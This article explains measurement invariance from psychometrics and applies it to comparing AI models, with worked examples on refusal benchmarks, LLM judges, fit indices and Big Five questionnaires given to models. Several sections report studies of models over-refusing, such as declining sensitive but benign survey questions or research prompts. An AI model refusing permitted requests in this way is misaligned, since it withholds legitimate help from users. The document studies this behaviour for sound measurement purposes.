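# Measurement invariance in AI evaluation: when a score means the same thing across models and domains

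## Scores, hidden traits and what makes a score comparable

Measurement invariance is a condition from psychometrics, the statistical study of tests and questionnaires. A test meets the condition when any two test-takers with the same amount of the property being measured have the same expected score, whichever groups they belong to. Psychologists developed it to compare people across countries, languages and sexes. AI researchers now compare language models across developers, sizes and generations, and the soundness of those comparisons depends on the same condition.

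Two language models can refuse harmful requests equally often and still get different safety scores. Suppose a benchmark (a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule) puts the same requests to both, and a judge, usually another language model, labels each reply as refusal or compliance. One model refuses in a single sentence. The other also explains why the request is dangerous and what the user could lawfully do instead. If the judge mistakes some of these explanations for help, the second model is scored as less safe, although its tendency to refuse is just as strong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which two systems each comply with exactly half of the attacks and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both, yet the expected attack success rates are 46 and 60 per cent.

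Judges do make this mistake. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that take audio input, compares its judge with human annotators on 500 replies. The judge wrongly flagged 43 as unsafe, and in all 43 the model had clearly refused before giving a harmless explanation. Such errors distort comparisons between models when they affect some models more than others. Chouldechova and colleagues point to an earlier study of jailbreaking (coaxing a model into complying with requests it should refuse) in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour typical of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

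The distortion can be large. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa, and measured how much more often each model refused the sensitive questions than the benign ones. Three annotators reread 500 replies that the judge had labelled refusals and found, by majority vote, that 136 contained an answer. After the researchers relabelled such replies throughout the data, this gap fell from 20.5 percentage points to 1.9 for FANAR-1.9B, a small Arabic-specialised model that tends to hedge at length. It fell from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B, and hardly changed or rose slightly for the other 24 models. The average over all 26 fell only from 7.3 to 6.2, so checking the judge on the average alone would have revealed little error.

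### The formal condition

A construct, or trait, is the property that a test is meant to measure, here the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Nobody observes it directly. An indicator, or item, is one observed response that counts as evidence of the trait, such as the judge's label on one reply. Groups are the sets of test-takers or conditions whose scores are compared, such as model families (models that share a developer or a base model, like Qwen or Llama), size classes or languages. In principle, these terms transfer easily from people to models. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, observes that benchmarks and psychological tests have closely matching parts, but that the theory of what a score means is far more mature in psychology.

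Write X for the response to an indicator. Measurement invariance is then the equation

P(X | trait, group) = P(X | trait)

for every response, every trait level and every group. The left side is the probability of a response from a test-taker with a given trait level who belongs to a given group. The right side leaves the group out. If the two are equal, then for someone who already knows how strongly a model tends to refuse, learning who built it adds nothing to the prediction of its score. In the opening case the equation fails, because the label "compliance" is likelier for the talkative model at the same trait level. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, carry this definition over to AI from a 1993 paper by the psychometrician Meredith.

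An item that violates the equation shows differential item functioning (DIF), which older papers call item bias. Impact is a real difference between groups in the trait. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, insist on distinguishing the two. If a developer trains its models harder to refuse, they will presumably refuse more, and a benchmark should reflect that difference, which is impact. A gap between two average scores may come from impact, DIF or both, and the averages alone are not enough to tell which.

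The equation also predicts the score from the trait, whereas a benchmark user has the score and wants to estimate the trait. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that invariance alone does not guarantee that equal scores imply equal expected traits across groups. Suppose the items work identically in both groups, the trait accounts for 80 per cent of the variance of the total score in each, and one group's average trait is a full unit higher. Two test-takers with the same total, one from each group, then differ in expected trait by 0.2 units. This happens because the remaining 20 per cent of the variance is noise, so the best estimate of an individual's trait is partly based on their group's average. With a more precise test, where the trait accounts for 95 per cent of the variance, the difference shrinks to 0.05 units.

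Whether a language model has traits depends on what a construct is, and Freiesleben sets out three views. On the causal view, which Borsboom defends, a construct must exist and cause the differences in scores. Messick and Kane ask only whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) hold that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other constructs and to observations. Freiesleben recommends this last view for language models, because research into their internals has so far found mechanisms for narrow behaviours and little that corresponds to something as broad as reasoning. One can write the invariance equation on any of these views. But without the causal view, "the same trait level" can only mean the same level according to a statistical model of the responses, so a test of invariance is no better than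 that model.

### Two measurement models

For scores on a continuous scale the usual choice is the linear factor model:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected score when the trait is at zero, which analysts usually set at the average of a reference group. The loading is the change in the score when the trait rises by one unit. Error covers everything else that affects the score.

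Suppose that models rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they would object to a harmful task, and that for family A the item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8 on caution, the hidden trait. The expected rating is 3.8 for a model one unit above zero on the trait and 4.6 for a model two units above. Suppose family B has the same loading but an intercept of 3.5, perhaps because its models tend to choose high numbers. A family B model at one unit then has an expected rating of 4.3. An analyst who reads that rating on family A's scale will overestimate the model's caution by about 0.6 units (the 0.5 difference in intercepts divided by the loading of 0.8).

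Items with only two outcomes, such as refused or complied, need a curve that stays between 0 and 1. Item response theory (IRT) is the family of models that predict each response from the test-taker's trait level and the properties of the item. Its two-parameter logistic form, which Borsboom and colleagues take from Birnbaum's work of 1968, is

P(X = 1) = exp[a(t − b)] / (1 + exp[a(t − b)])

where t is the trait level, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. Difficulty is the trait level at which the probability is exactly one half. Discrimination governs how steeply the probability climbs around that point.

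Suppose X = 1 means a refusal, and a harmful prompt has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. A model at trait level 0 refuses it 27 per cent of the time, a model at 0.5 half the time, and a model at 1 about 73 per cent of the time. If the same prompt has a difficulty of 1 for another model family, say because its wording hides the harm from models with that training, a model at trait level 1 in that family refuses only half the time, which is 23 percentage points lower than the rate for a model with the same trait level in the first family.

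Discrimination in the logistic model corresponds to the loading in the factor model. Difficulty corresponds to the intercept with the sign reversed, since a higher difficulty lowers the expected score and a higher intercept raises it. In the logistic model, invariance means that each item has the same curve, and so the same a and b, in every group. In the factor model, equal loadings and intercepts across groups are enough for equal expected scores at a given trait level, though the full equation also requires the errors to have the same distribution. Psychometricians classify invariance as configural, metric or scalar, depending on how much of this holds.

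### Reliability, robustness, validity and equal averages

Evaluators most often check reliability, the tendency of a measurement to give the same score on repetition, but reliability does not show that scores are comparable. A judge that mistakes the same style of refusal for compliance on every run produces perfectly repeatable scores. Agreement between judges has the same limit. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses three judgments per reply from prompt variants of one judge model, with a mean agreement of .747 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The paper acknowledges that agreement between the judge and a human rater would not expose errors that both make. Agreement among a test's items does not help much either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes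 an experiment in which language models' answers to a human personality questionnaire had good internal consistency, but the factor structure found in people fitted those answers badly.

A score is robust if it changes little when someone perturbs the test, for instance by rewording the prompt. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biological research prompts, then reran a subset of the prompts on five of them under four alternative system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three, although the ranking of providers did not change. But a steadier score may not be more comparable across models. Nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same reason code, and the researchers suspect that they came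 from a few fixed refusal templates somewhere in the company's access path. If they are right, a refusal reflects a filter for the Anthropic models and the model's own assessment of the request for the others.

Validity is the broadest of these ideas. A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Sühr and colleagues call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations, but it is not sufficient. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining undesirable behaviour as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus". A computer could count these replies without error for every model, and the count would be invariant, but it would not measure safety.

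An item that fails invariance can still be useful. Borsboom and colleagues imagine a questionnaire for measuring height that includes the statement "I would do well on a basketball team". A woman of 5.8 feet agrees because she pictures a women's team, while a man of the same height does not because he pictures a men's team. The item has DIF by sex, but deleting it would discard good evidence of how tall people are for their sex.

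Validity also has to be established first, because the equation conditions on one identifiable trait. It is far from certain that safety benchmarks measure such a trait. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same safety concept often produced different rankings, and for refusal, safety detection and bias the correlations were frequently near or below zero. They also fitted a one-parameter IRT model, which omits discrimination, to pairs of benchmarks and tested whether one shared trait predicted held-out answers as well as two separate traits. Using separate traits improved prediction more for pairs within a safety concept (a gain of 0.032 in AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy with a maximum of 1) than for pairs within a capability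 concept (0.012).

The scoring method explained much of the pattern. When the researchers split the benchmarks into those scored by a model and all others, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings, but a shared concept did not. When they divided the benchmarks more finely, both predicted similar rankings, and format was the stronger predictor. They do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like refusal may have several dimensions. But two models that show the same tendency to refuse on one benchmark may not show it on another.

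Invariance makes models' scores comparable but doesn't require their averages to be equal, as Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) stress in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*. Without invariance, equal scores don't show that two models are equally cautious. If the judge undercounts a cautious model's refusals, that model can get the same score as a careless one.

### From fair testing to AI benchmarks

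One of the two origins of measurement invariance is factor analysis, the statistical search for a few hidden variables behind many observed ones. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, factor analysts worried early on that a factor structure found in one population might not hold in a selected part of it. In 1971 Jöreskog showed how to fit the factor model to several groups at once, which made invariance testable. Meredith's 1993 paper gave the general definition of invariance and the hierarchy of its levels.

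The other source is work on fair testing in education and hiring. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* quotes Scheuneman's 1975 definition, under which an item is unbiased if people of the same ability have the same probability of answering it correctly, whatever their group. In *Contingency Table Models for Assessing Item Bias*, Mellenbergh (1982) turned this definition into statistical models that compare groups at matched ability. Millsap later did much to join the two traditions and to separate DIF from impact. Still, Leitgöb and colleagues cite a review which found that very few comparative studies in the social sciences test for invariance before making comparisons.

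AI evaluation researchers approached the subject through construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) filtered 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences by keyword, by an automated screen and by hand, then had 29 experts code the remaining 445 benchmark papers. About 78 per cent defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Just over half (53.4 per cent) offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since agreement was moderate (kappa = .524) on the 46 papers that the team reviewed twice. The kinds of validity the review lists, from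 face validity to discriminant validity, do not include invariance.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats measurement invariance as a formal requirement whenever researchers compare groups on a construct and interpret the difference as real. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists it alongside reliability and validity, and extends it to languages, task domains and deployment settings.

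Researchers compare AI models on five main kinds of score. A benchmark score is the share of prompts in a fixed set on which a model gives the response that the scoring rule counts. A questionnaire score adds up a model's ratings of statements about itself, often on scales psychologists wrote for people. A probe score comes from a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to detect a property such as deception. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks those activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its scores measure how well the features rebuild the activations or match recognisable concepts. A reasoning-faithfulness score estimates how far a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer.

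## Three levels of measurement invariance and the comparisons each permits

Psychometricians test for invariance by fitting the factor model to several groups at once, then requiring more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups. At first, each item's intercept and loading can differ between groups.

Configural invariance requires that the same items reflect the same traits in every group, but the loadings can differ between groups. Metric invariance also requires each item's loading to be equal across groups, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) includes a fourth level, strict invariance, which adds equal error variances. These constraints apply across groups, not across items, so a questionnaire with scalar invariance can have one item with a loading of 0.4 and another with a loading of 0.9, as long as each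 item's loading is the same in every group.

### What each level permits

Suppose models from two families rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they would object to six harmful tasks. In family A, all six ratings depend on caution, but in family B, three depend on caution and three on a habit of lecturing the user. The average rating then measures caution in family A and a blend of two traits in family B, so the averages can't be meaningfully compared. Configural invariance rules this case out. It lets an evaluator conclude that the ratings have the same structure in both families, but not that one family is more cautious than the other.

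Researchers disagree about which level of invariance shows that the trait is the same across groups. Baghaei, Strietholt and Christiansen (2026), in *A large-scale empirical investigation of measurement invariance decisions*, write that configural invariance guarantees this, while *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* says that metric invariance does. Neither level guarantees it, because two different traits could produce the same pattern of loadings.

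Under metric invariance, the trait has the same unit in every group. Suppose one item has a loading of 0.8 in both families, and a round of safety training raises caution by half a unit. If the training changes only caution and not how the item works, the expected rating rises by 0.4 points in either family. Each family's intercept is the same before and after training, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rating from the other. An evaluator can therefore compare how much the training changed caution in each family, how widely caution varies within each, and how steeply it rises with model size. In statistical terms, variances, covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients become comparable.

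Average levels require scalar invariance. Errors average out to zero, so the observed mean of a group on an item is

observed mean = intercept + loading × trait mean

Subtracting family A's mean from family B's gives, when the loadings are equal,

gap = loading × trait difference + intercept difference

Only the first term depends on caution. Suppose the trait mean is 0.5 and the loading is 0.8 in both families, but the intercept is 2.0 in family A and 2.4 in family B. The observed means are then 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4 and 2.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.8. Family B scores 0.4 points higher although the two families are equally cautious. An evaluator who assumed scalar invariance would divide that difference by the loading and conclude that family B is half a unit more cautious.

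If the evaluator knew the intercepts, subtracting 0.4 from every family B rating would repair the comparison. No such constant exists once the loadings differ too. Keep the intercepts and raise family B's loading to 1.2. At trait level t, the gap between two equally cautious models is now 0.4 + 0.4t:

| Trait level | Expected rating, family A | Expected rating, family B | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
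| −1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Reckless models get the same rating in both families, but the ratings of very cautious models differ by more than a point between families. Comparisons of change are also misleading. Safety training that adds half a unit of caution raises the rating by 0.4 points in family A and 0.6 in family B, so it appears to work 50 per cent better in family B.

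### Fitting the models and comparing their fit

Because the trait is not observed, it has no natural unit or zero point. Doubling every trait value and halving every loading leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale before estimating the model, for instance by setting one item's loading to 1, or the trait's mean to 0 and its variance to 1 in a reference group. Klopp and Klößner (2023), in *Scaling Metric Measurement Invariance Models*, prove that the choice of scaling restriction does not affect how well the metric model fits. Their proof applies when the analyst imposes the restriction in only one group and lets the equal loadings carry the scale over to the others.

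A single item's loading cannot be tested by itself. Suppose an item's loading appears one and a half times as large in family B. The item may be more sensitive there, or caution may vary more among family B's models. Distinguishing these explanations requires the other items, so a test of invariance always compares items with one another.

With the scale fixed, the analyst fits the models in order. *Testing for Measurement Invariance*, from the documentation for the statistics program Mplus, lists which parameters are free in each. The configural model gives every group its own loadings, intercepts and error variances, and sets the trait mean to zero in all of them. Those zeros are a convention, so the model doesn't estimate how the groups' trait means differ. The metric model holds the loadings equal across groups and keeps the means at zero. The scalar model also holds the intercepts equal,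 and it is the first to estimate a trait mean for each group other than the reference group.

Each of these models is a special case of the one before it, so adding constraints can never improve the fit, and the analyst checks whether it gets much worse. The basic measure of misfit is chi-square (χ²), which reflects the distance between the means and covariances the model implies and those in the data. If the new constraints are true, chi-square should rise by roughly the number of constraints. In a large sample, however, even a trivial difference between groups makes the rise statistically significant. *Measurement invariance across age, gender, ethnicity, and psychopathology* therefore uses a second index when a model fails the chi-square test.

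That index is the comparative fit index (CFI), which sets the model's misfit against that of a baseline model in which the items are unrelated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ² of baseline − df of baseline)

The degrees of freedom (df) are the number of means, variances and covariances in the data minus the number of values the program was free to choose. A CFI of .95 means that the model removes 95 per cent of the baseline's excess misfit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) instead spreads the excess misfit over the degrees of freedom and the sample. For G groups with N test-takers in total,

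RMSEA = √[G × (χ² − df) / (df × N)]

The best possible RMSEA is zero. By the usual rules of thumb, a level of invariance fails if the new constraints lower the CFI by more than .01 or raise the RMSEA by more than .015. Both formulas account for the degrees of freedom, so either index can improve slightly when the constraints are true.

### Simulated men and women

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, applied these rules to answers from a language model. They prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to fill in questionnaires as British people of a stated age and sex. They averaged the answers to each item over three wordings of the prompt. One of their four studies used a 25-item questionnaire on confidence with information technology, and its groups were 153 simulated men and 178 simulated women.

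| Model | χ² | df | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1114.49 | 520 | .954 | .083 |
| Metric | 1151.36 | 539 | .953 | .083 |
| Scalar | 1423.97 | 558 | .932 | .097 |
| Strict | 1455.27 | 583 | .931 | .095 |

The paper gives the RMSEA for the configural model only; the other three values follow from its chi-squares and the formula above.

The configural model fits well by its CFI, but its RMSEA is slightly above the .08 that the researchers call acceptable. Equating the loadings adds 19 constraints, which is the 25 items minus one for each of the six traits, because the analyst has to fix each trait's unit anyway. The CFI hardly changes, so metric invariance holds. Equating the intercepts adds another 19 constraints and raises chi-square by about 273. The CFI falls by .021, twice the permitted amount, while the RMSEA rises by .014, just within its limit.

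The researchers had said they would accept a level only if both indices passed, so scalar invariance fails by their own rule. They still count their hypothesis of invariance between the sexes as supported, and their abstract reports full invariance. The small change in fit from the scalar to the strict model does not support that claim, because the strict model keeps the equal intercepts that fitted badly. With this evidence, one could compare how confidence varies with age among the simulated men and among the simulated women, but a difference between their average scores could come from unequal intercepts.

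The same model gave different results on other questionnaires. On a new scale about shame and guilt over using AI, the CFI for simulated men and women stayed between .993 and .996 at all four levels. Some of that good fit is expected because the researchers had used the simulated answers to select the scale's items. On a scale about noticing climate change, the structure fitted poorly from the outset (a CFI of .827), and equating the intercepts lowered it to .640. An evaluator therefore cannot establish invariance once for a model and assume it holds for other questionnaires or groups.

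When Cipriani and colleagues compared simulated answers to the technology questionnaire with those of real people, the CFI fell from .953 to .937 at the metric step, so the two groups may not even share a unit for the trait. The simulated respondents also all come from one model, and the researchers concede that treating the randomness of its output as differences between individuals may be a category error. If so, the 331 sets of answers are not a sample of 331 test-takers, and the usual significance tests are not justified.

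### Why the rules can mislead with many groups

The usual rules for judging invariance work best with a handful of groups, but an evaluation may cover dozens of model families. According to an OECD report on international surveys, the drop in the comparative fit index (CFI) can be a poor guide when there are many countries. The data often meet the standard for metric invariance, while the standard for scalar invariance appears to be too strict.

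Baghaei and colleagues tried the procedure on 33 questionnaire scales answered by students or teachers in 32 education systems. Their cut-offs, taken from simulations with 10 or 20 groups, allowed the CFI to fall by only .004. Nineteen scales failed at the configural level, six reached metric invariance, and one of those six also reached scalar invariance. They then fitted IRT models to the same answers and measured how far each item's response curve in each country lay from a curve common to all countries. With a cut-off of .25 for that distance, 32 of the 33 scales passed under one IRT model and 31 under another.

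The two methods test different things. Fit indices for the whole model add up many small deviations across items and countries, so a scale can fail even if no single deviation is large. The distance measure detects large deviations in individual items. But the choice of cut-off matters at least as much as the choice of method. Earlier work recommended a cut-off of .10, at which each of the 33 scales would have had at least one deviant item in at least one country.

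A good overall fit index can also hide poor fit in individual groups. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed a survey in which 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions answered 12 questions about scientists. The configural model for all 68 had a CFI of .956. When they fitted the same structure to each country separately, the CFI was .591 in Albania and .761 in Ghana, and only 37 of the 68 met the more lenient of two sets of criteria. The survey weights account for part of this misfit. Without them, Albania's CFI was .898 and 56 of the 68 met the same criteria. Someone comparing thirty model families should therefore check the fit in each family, and report the size of the differences in loadings and intercepts, before relying on one index for all of them.

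### Right-or-wrong items

For two-valued items such as refusals, psychometricians often assume that a continuous inclination lies behind each answer, and that the model refuses when this inclination exceeds a threshold. The threshold takes over the role of the intercept. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s,

P(refusal) = Φ[(loading × trait − threshold) / s]

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z. Doubling the loading, the threshold and s together leaves the probability unchanged, so the data reveal only their ratios. An analyst who leaves s free in each group cannot tell a difference in loadings from a difference in noise. For this reason, Tse and colleagues explain, the metric model for two-valued items is equivalent to the configural one, and analysts usually test loadings and thresholds together. That leaves configural,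 scalar and strict invariance. The Mplus documentation does include a metric model for such items under maximum likelihood estimation, which fixes the error variance at one in every group. The separate test of the loadings is then possible only because the analyst has assumed that all groups are equally noisy.

Unequal noise also distorts refusal rates. Two families could both have a loading of 1 and a threshold of 1, but with s equal to 1 in the first and 1.5 in the second, perhaps because the second family's replies depend more on incidental wording. At trait level 0, the first family would refuse 16 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent. At trait level 2, the order reverses, with rates of 84 and 75 per cent. In IRT terms, difficulty is the threshold divided by the loading, and discrimination is proportional to the loading divided by s, so the two families have the same difficulty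 but different discrimination. Equal IRT curves imply equal noise in this sense, but equal loadings and thresholds do not.

Tse and colleagues simulated the consequences for a ten-item test. Two groups had the same average trait, but the error variance on three items was 2.25 times as large in one group. A standard t-test on the average scores should give a false positive in 5 per cent of such datasets. With two-valued items, the rate was as high as 18.16 per cent. Comparing estimated trait means instead of average scores solves the problem only if the model also sets error variances equal across groups for the items that are equally noisy in both. For items with three or more ordered answers, such as agreement ratings, a correctly specified scalar model is enough for comparing trait means, but comparing average scores still requires strict invariance.

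A refusal rate is an average score over two-valued items, so comparing refusal rates depends on strict invariance, the level that researchers most often leave untested. Of 31 psychology papers from 2017 and 2018 that used the multi-group factor model on items with ordered categories, 18 stopped before testing it.

### What analysts do when a level fails

Under partial invariance, the analyst lets the loadings or intercepts of items that lack invariance differ between groups and keeps the rest equal. The other items serve as anchors that put the groups on a common scale. The method assumes that these anchors work the same way in each group. *Facing off with Scylla and Charybdis* (van de Schoot, Kluytmans and colleagues, 2013) simulated a four-item questionnaire with 500 respondents in each group and a true trait difference of 0.5. When two of the intercepts were one point higher in one group,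 the scalar model's estimate of the trait difference was 2.37. Letting those two intercepts differ between groups brought the estimate to 0.50.

The researchers knew which two to free because they had created the data. In practice, an analyst must search for the deviant items, using either the overall fit or tests of one item at a time. *What cultural values determine student self-efficacy?* warns that this search becomes error-prone as the number of items grows and laborious as the number of groups does.

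Approximate invariance keeps all the items and requires their parameters to be nearly equal across groups. The analyst uses a Bayesian model with a prior distribution for how large the differences between groups are likely to be. A normal prior with mean zero and variance .01, for example, puts about 95 per cent of its probability on intercept differences smaller than 0.2 points. This method suits a questionnaire with many small differences that roughly cancel out, but not one with a few large differences. In the previous example, which had two deviant intercepts, it gave trait differences between 1.12 and 1.95, depending on the variance of the prior.

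van de Schoot and colleagues recommend the method when many intercepts differ slightly, but their simulation gives only weak support for this. With differences of 0.02 points on all four items, approximate invariance under the two tightest priors estimated the trait difference at 0.537 and 0.533, and the ordinary scalar model at 0.536. The test was not a favourable one, since all four differences had the same sign and could not cancel.

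Alignment requires only configural invariance. In the configural model, each group's trait mean and variance can change without affecting the fit if the loadings and intercepts change to match. The alignment procedure searches for the means and variances that minimize the number of parameters that differ substantially between groups. If four of five items agree across two model families and the fifth does not, the procedure attributes the difference to the fifth item. This attribution is reasonable only when most parameters are nearly equal across groups. *The attitudes to inclusion and Teacher Efficacy for Inclusive Practices scales*, a study of Swiss teachers, follows the guideline that fewer than 25 per cent of the parameters should differ substantially.

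Yang and Ma used alignment after scalar invariance failed (the CFI fell from .950 to .921) and their partial-invariance model did not converge. Alignment produced a usable solution for two of the questionnaire's four traits, benevolence and openness. For the score based on these two traits, it changed the rank of 36 of the 68 countries and regions, with a median change of one place and a maximum of 11. The paper also reports that 62 changed rank compared with the original survey, but dropping the other two traits, not correcting for non-invariance, caused most of that change. Researchers still dispute whether such comparisons need invariance at all.

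All these methods fail if every item shifts in the same direction. In another of the simulations by van de Schoot and colleagues, all four intercepts were 0.2 points higher in one group. The true trait difference was again 0.5, but the scalar model estimated it at 0.88, partial invariance at 0.79, and approximate invariance at 0.86 to 0.90. This happens because, in the formula for the observed mean, raising an intercept by 0.4 when the loading is 0.8 changes the expected score as much as raising the trait by half a unit. If every item shifts this way, the scores look like those of a group with more of the trait, and the scalar model fits them perfectly.

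A judge that mislabels one model family's style of refusal as compliance on every prompt could produce such a shift, in this case downwards. The benchmark would then pass the invariance test but understate that family's caution. Finding the error requires evidence beyond the scores, such as the human rereading that Zahraei and colleagues arranged.

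## Human questionnaires given to language models

Configural invariance means that the same items reflect the same traits in every group. It is hardest to assume when comparing people with language models. Psychologists built personality questionnaires around patterns in human answers. For example, people who enjoy parties also tend to like meeting strangers, and that correlation is the evidence for a trait called extraversion. Language models' answers may not be correlated in the same way.

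Most of this research uses the Big Five personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). The questionnaires usually mix forward-keyed items, where agreeing indicates more of the trait, with reverse-keyed items, where agreeing indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Before adding up the answers, the analyst flips the reverse-keyed ones, so a 4 on a 1-to-5 scale becomes a 2.

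### An invariance test that could not begin

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave two such questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. They also had answers from about a million people to the first questionnaire, which has 50 items. A consistent respondent's average on the forward-keyed items should be close to their average on the reverse-keyed items after their scores are flipped. In people, the difference was close to zero on average. It was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two models, which tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. GPT-4's difference was larger than that of 89 per cent of people, which is high but still within the human range.

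Factor analysis needs respondents whose answers differ, but without assigned personas the language models gave nearly the same answers every time. So for the second questionnaire, which has 60 items, the researchers asked each model to answer as 100 invented people, such as a vegan with a marketing job who does yoga every day. They then fitted the factor models that psychologists use for human answers and required a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least .95. The table gives averages over the five traits for the condition in which the language models could see their earlier answers. Alpha measures how strongly the items of a scale correlate with each other, and its maximum is 1.

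| Respondents | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three sub-factors per trait | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .49 | .61 | .94 |
| GPT-3.5 | .74 | .39 | .72 |
| GPT-4 | .78 | .55 | .92 |
| People | .79 | .90 | .87 |

The researchers did not run a multi-group test because no set of model answers came near an acceptable fit, and requiring equal loadings across groups could only have made the fit worse. Llama 2 had the highest alpha in the table but the worst fit with one factor per trait.

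The difference between language models and people is less clear than the conclusion suggests. A factor model with one factor per trait fits GPT-4's answers about as well as human answers, and it fits both badly. The difference appears with three sub-factors, a structure psychologists developed on human data. Psychologists improve the human fit to or near the usual standard by adding a factor for the general tendency to agree. When Sühr and colleagues tried this with the language models' answers, the program found no solution.

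In their later position paper, Sühr and colleagues argue that evaluators should not apply human traits to AI systems without evidence of invariance. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They also explain why a human-looking average is weak evidence of a human trait. In one reference sample, people's averages on the five traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66, close to the middle of the scale. A model that answers 4 to every item also averages near the middle, because its 4s on reverse-keyed items count as 2s. If half the items are reverse-keyed, its average is exactly 3.

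### Separating a trait from a response bias

A tendency to agree with everything is a response bias, a habit of answering towards one end of the scale whatever the item is about. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the difference between models comes from such biases. They gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, with each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Each model counted as one respondent. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including models from the Claude and GPT-5.4 families.

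Their response model is

answer = m + k × (trait − m) + bias + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. More of the trait raises the answers to forward-keyed items and lowers the answers to reverse-keyed items. More bias raises both. Once the noise has averaged out, a respondent's mean answer is

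forward-keyed mean = trait + bias

reverse-keyed mean = 2m − trait + bias

Subtracting one line from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. This gives an estimate of each:

trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

The two neuroticism items above are enough for a worked example without noise:

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias |
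|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Calm person | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Model C | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

For Model C, the trait is 3 + (5 − 3)/2 = 4 and the bias is (5 + 3)/2 − 3 = 1. Models A and B have the same trait level and differ only in bias. An evaluator who used only the first item would find Model A as anxious as the anxious person and Model B as calm as the calm one. Using only the second item would reverse the order, because the flipped scores are 2 for Model A and 4 for Model B.

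The two people in the table differ in the trait, so the one with the higher answer on the first item has the lower answer on the second. Models A and B differ in bias, so the one with the higher answer on the first item also has the higher answer on the second. The same holds for any number of respondents. If trait and bias are independent of each other,

covariance of forward and reverse means = variance of bias − variance of trait

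Respondents therefore differ more in the trait than in the bias when the two means correlate negatively, and more in the bias when they correlate positively. If each mean covers enough items to make the noise negligible, the bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the systematic variation, where r is the correlation.

Across the five traits, the correlation ranged from −.69 to −.82 in people and from +.61 to +.81 in models. The share of variation explained by bias is (1 + r)/2, where r is this correlation. For neuroticism, r was +.68 in models and −.82 in people, so bias explained 84 per cent of the variation between models and 9 per cent of the variation between people. Over all five traits, bias explained 81 to 90 per cent for models and 9 to 16 per cent for people.

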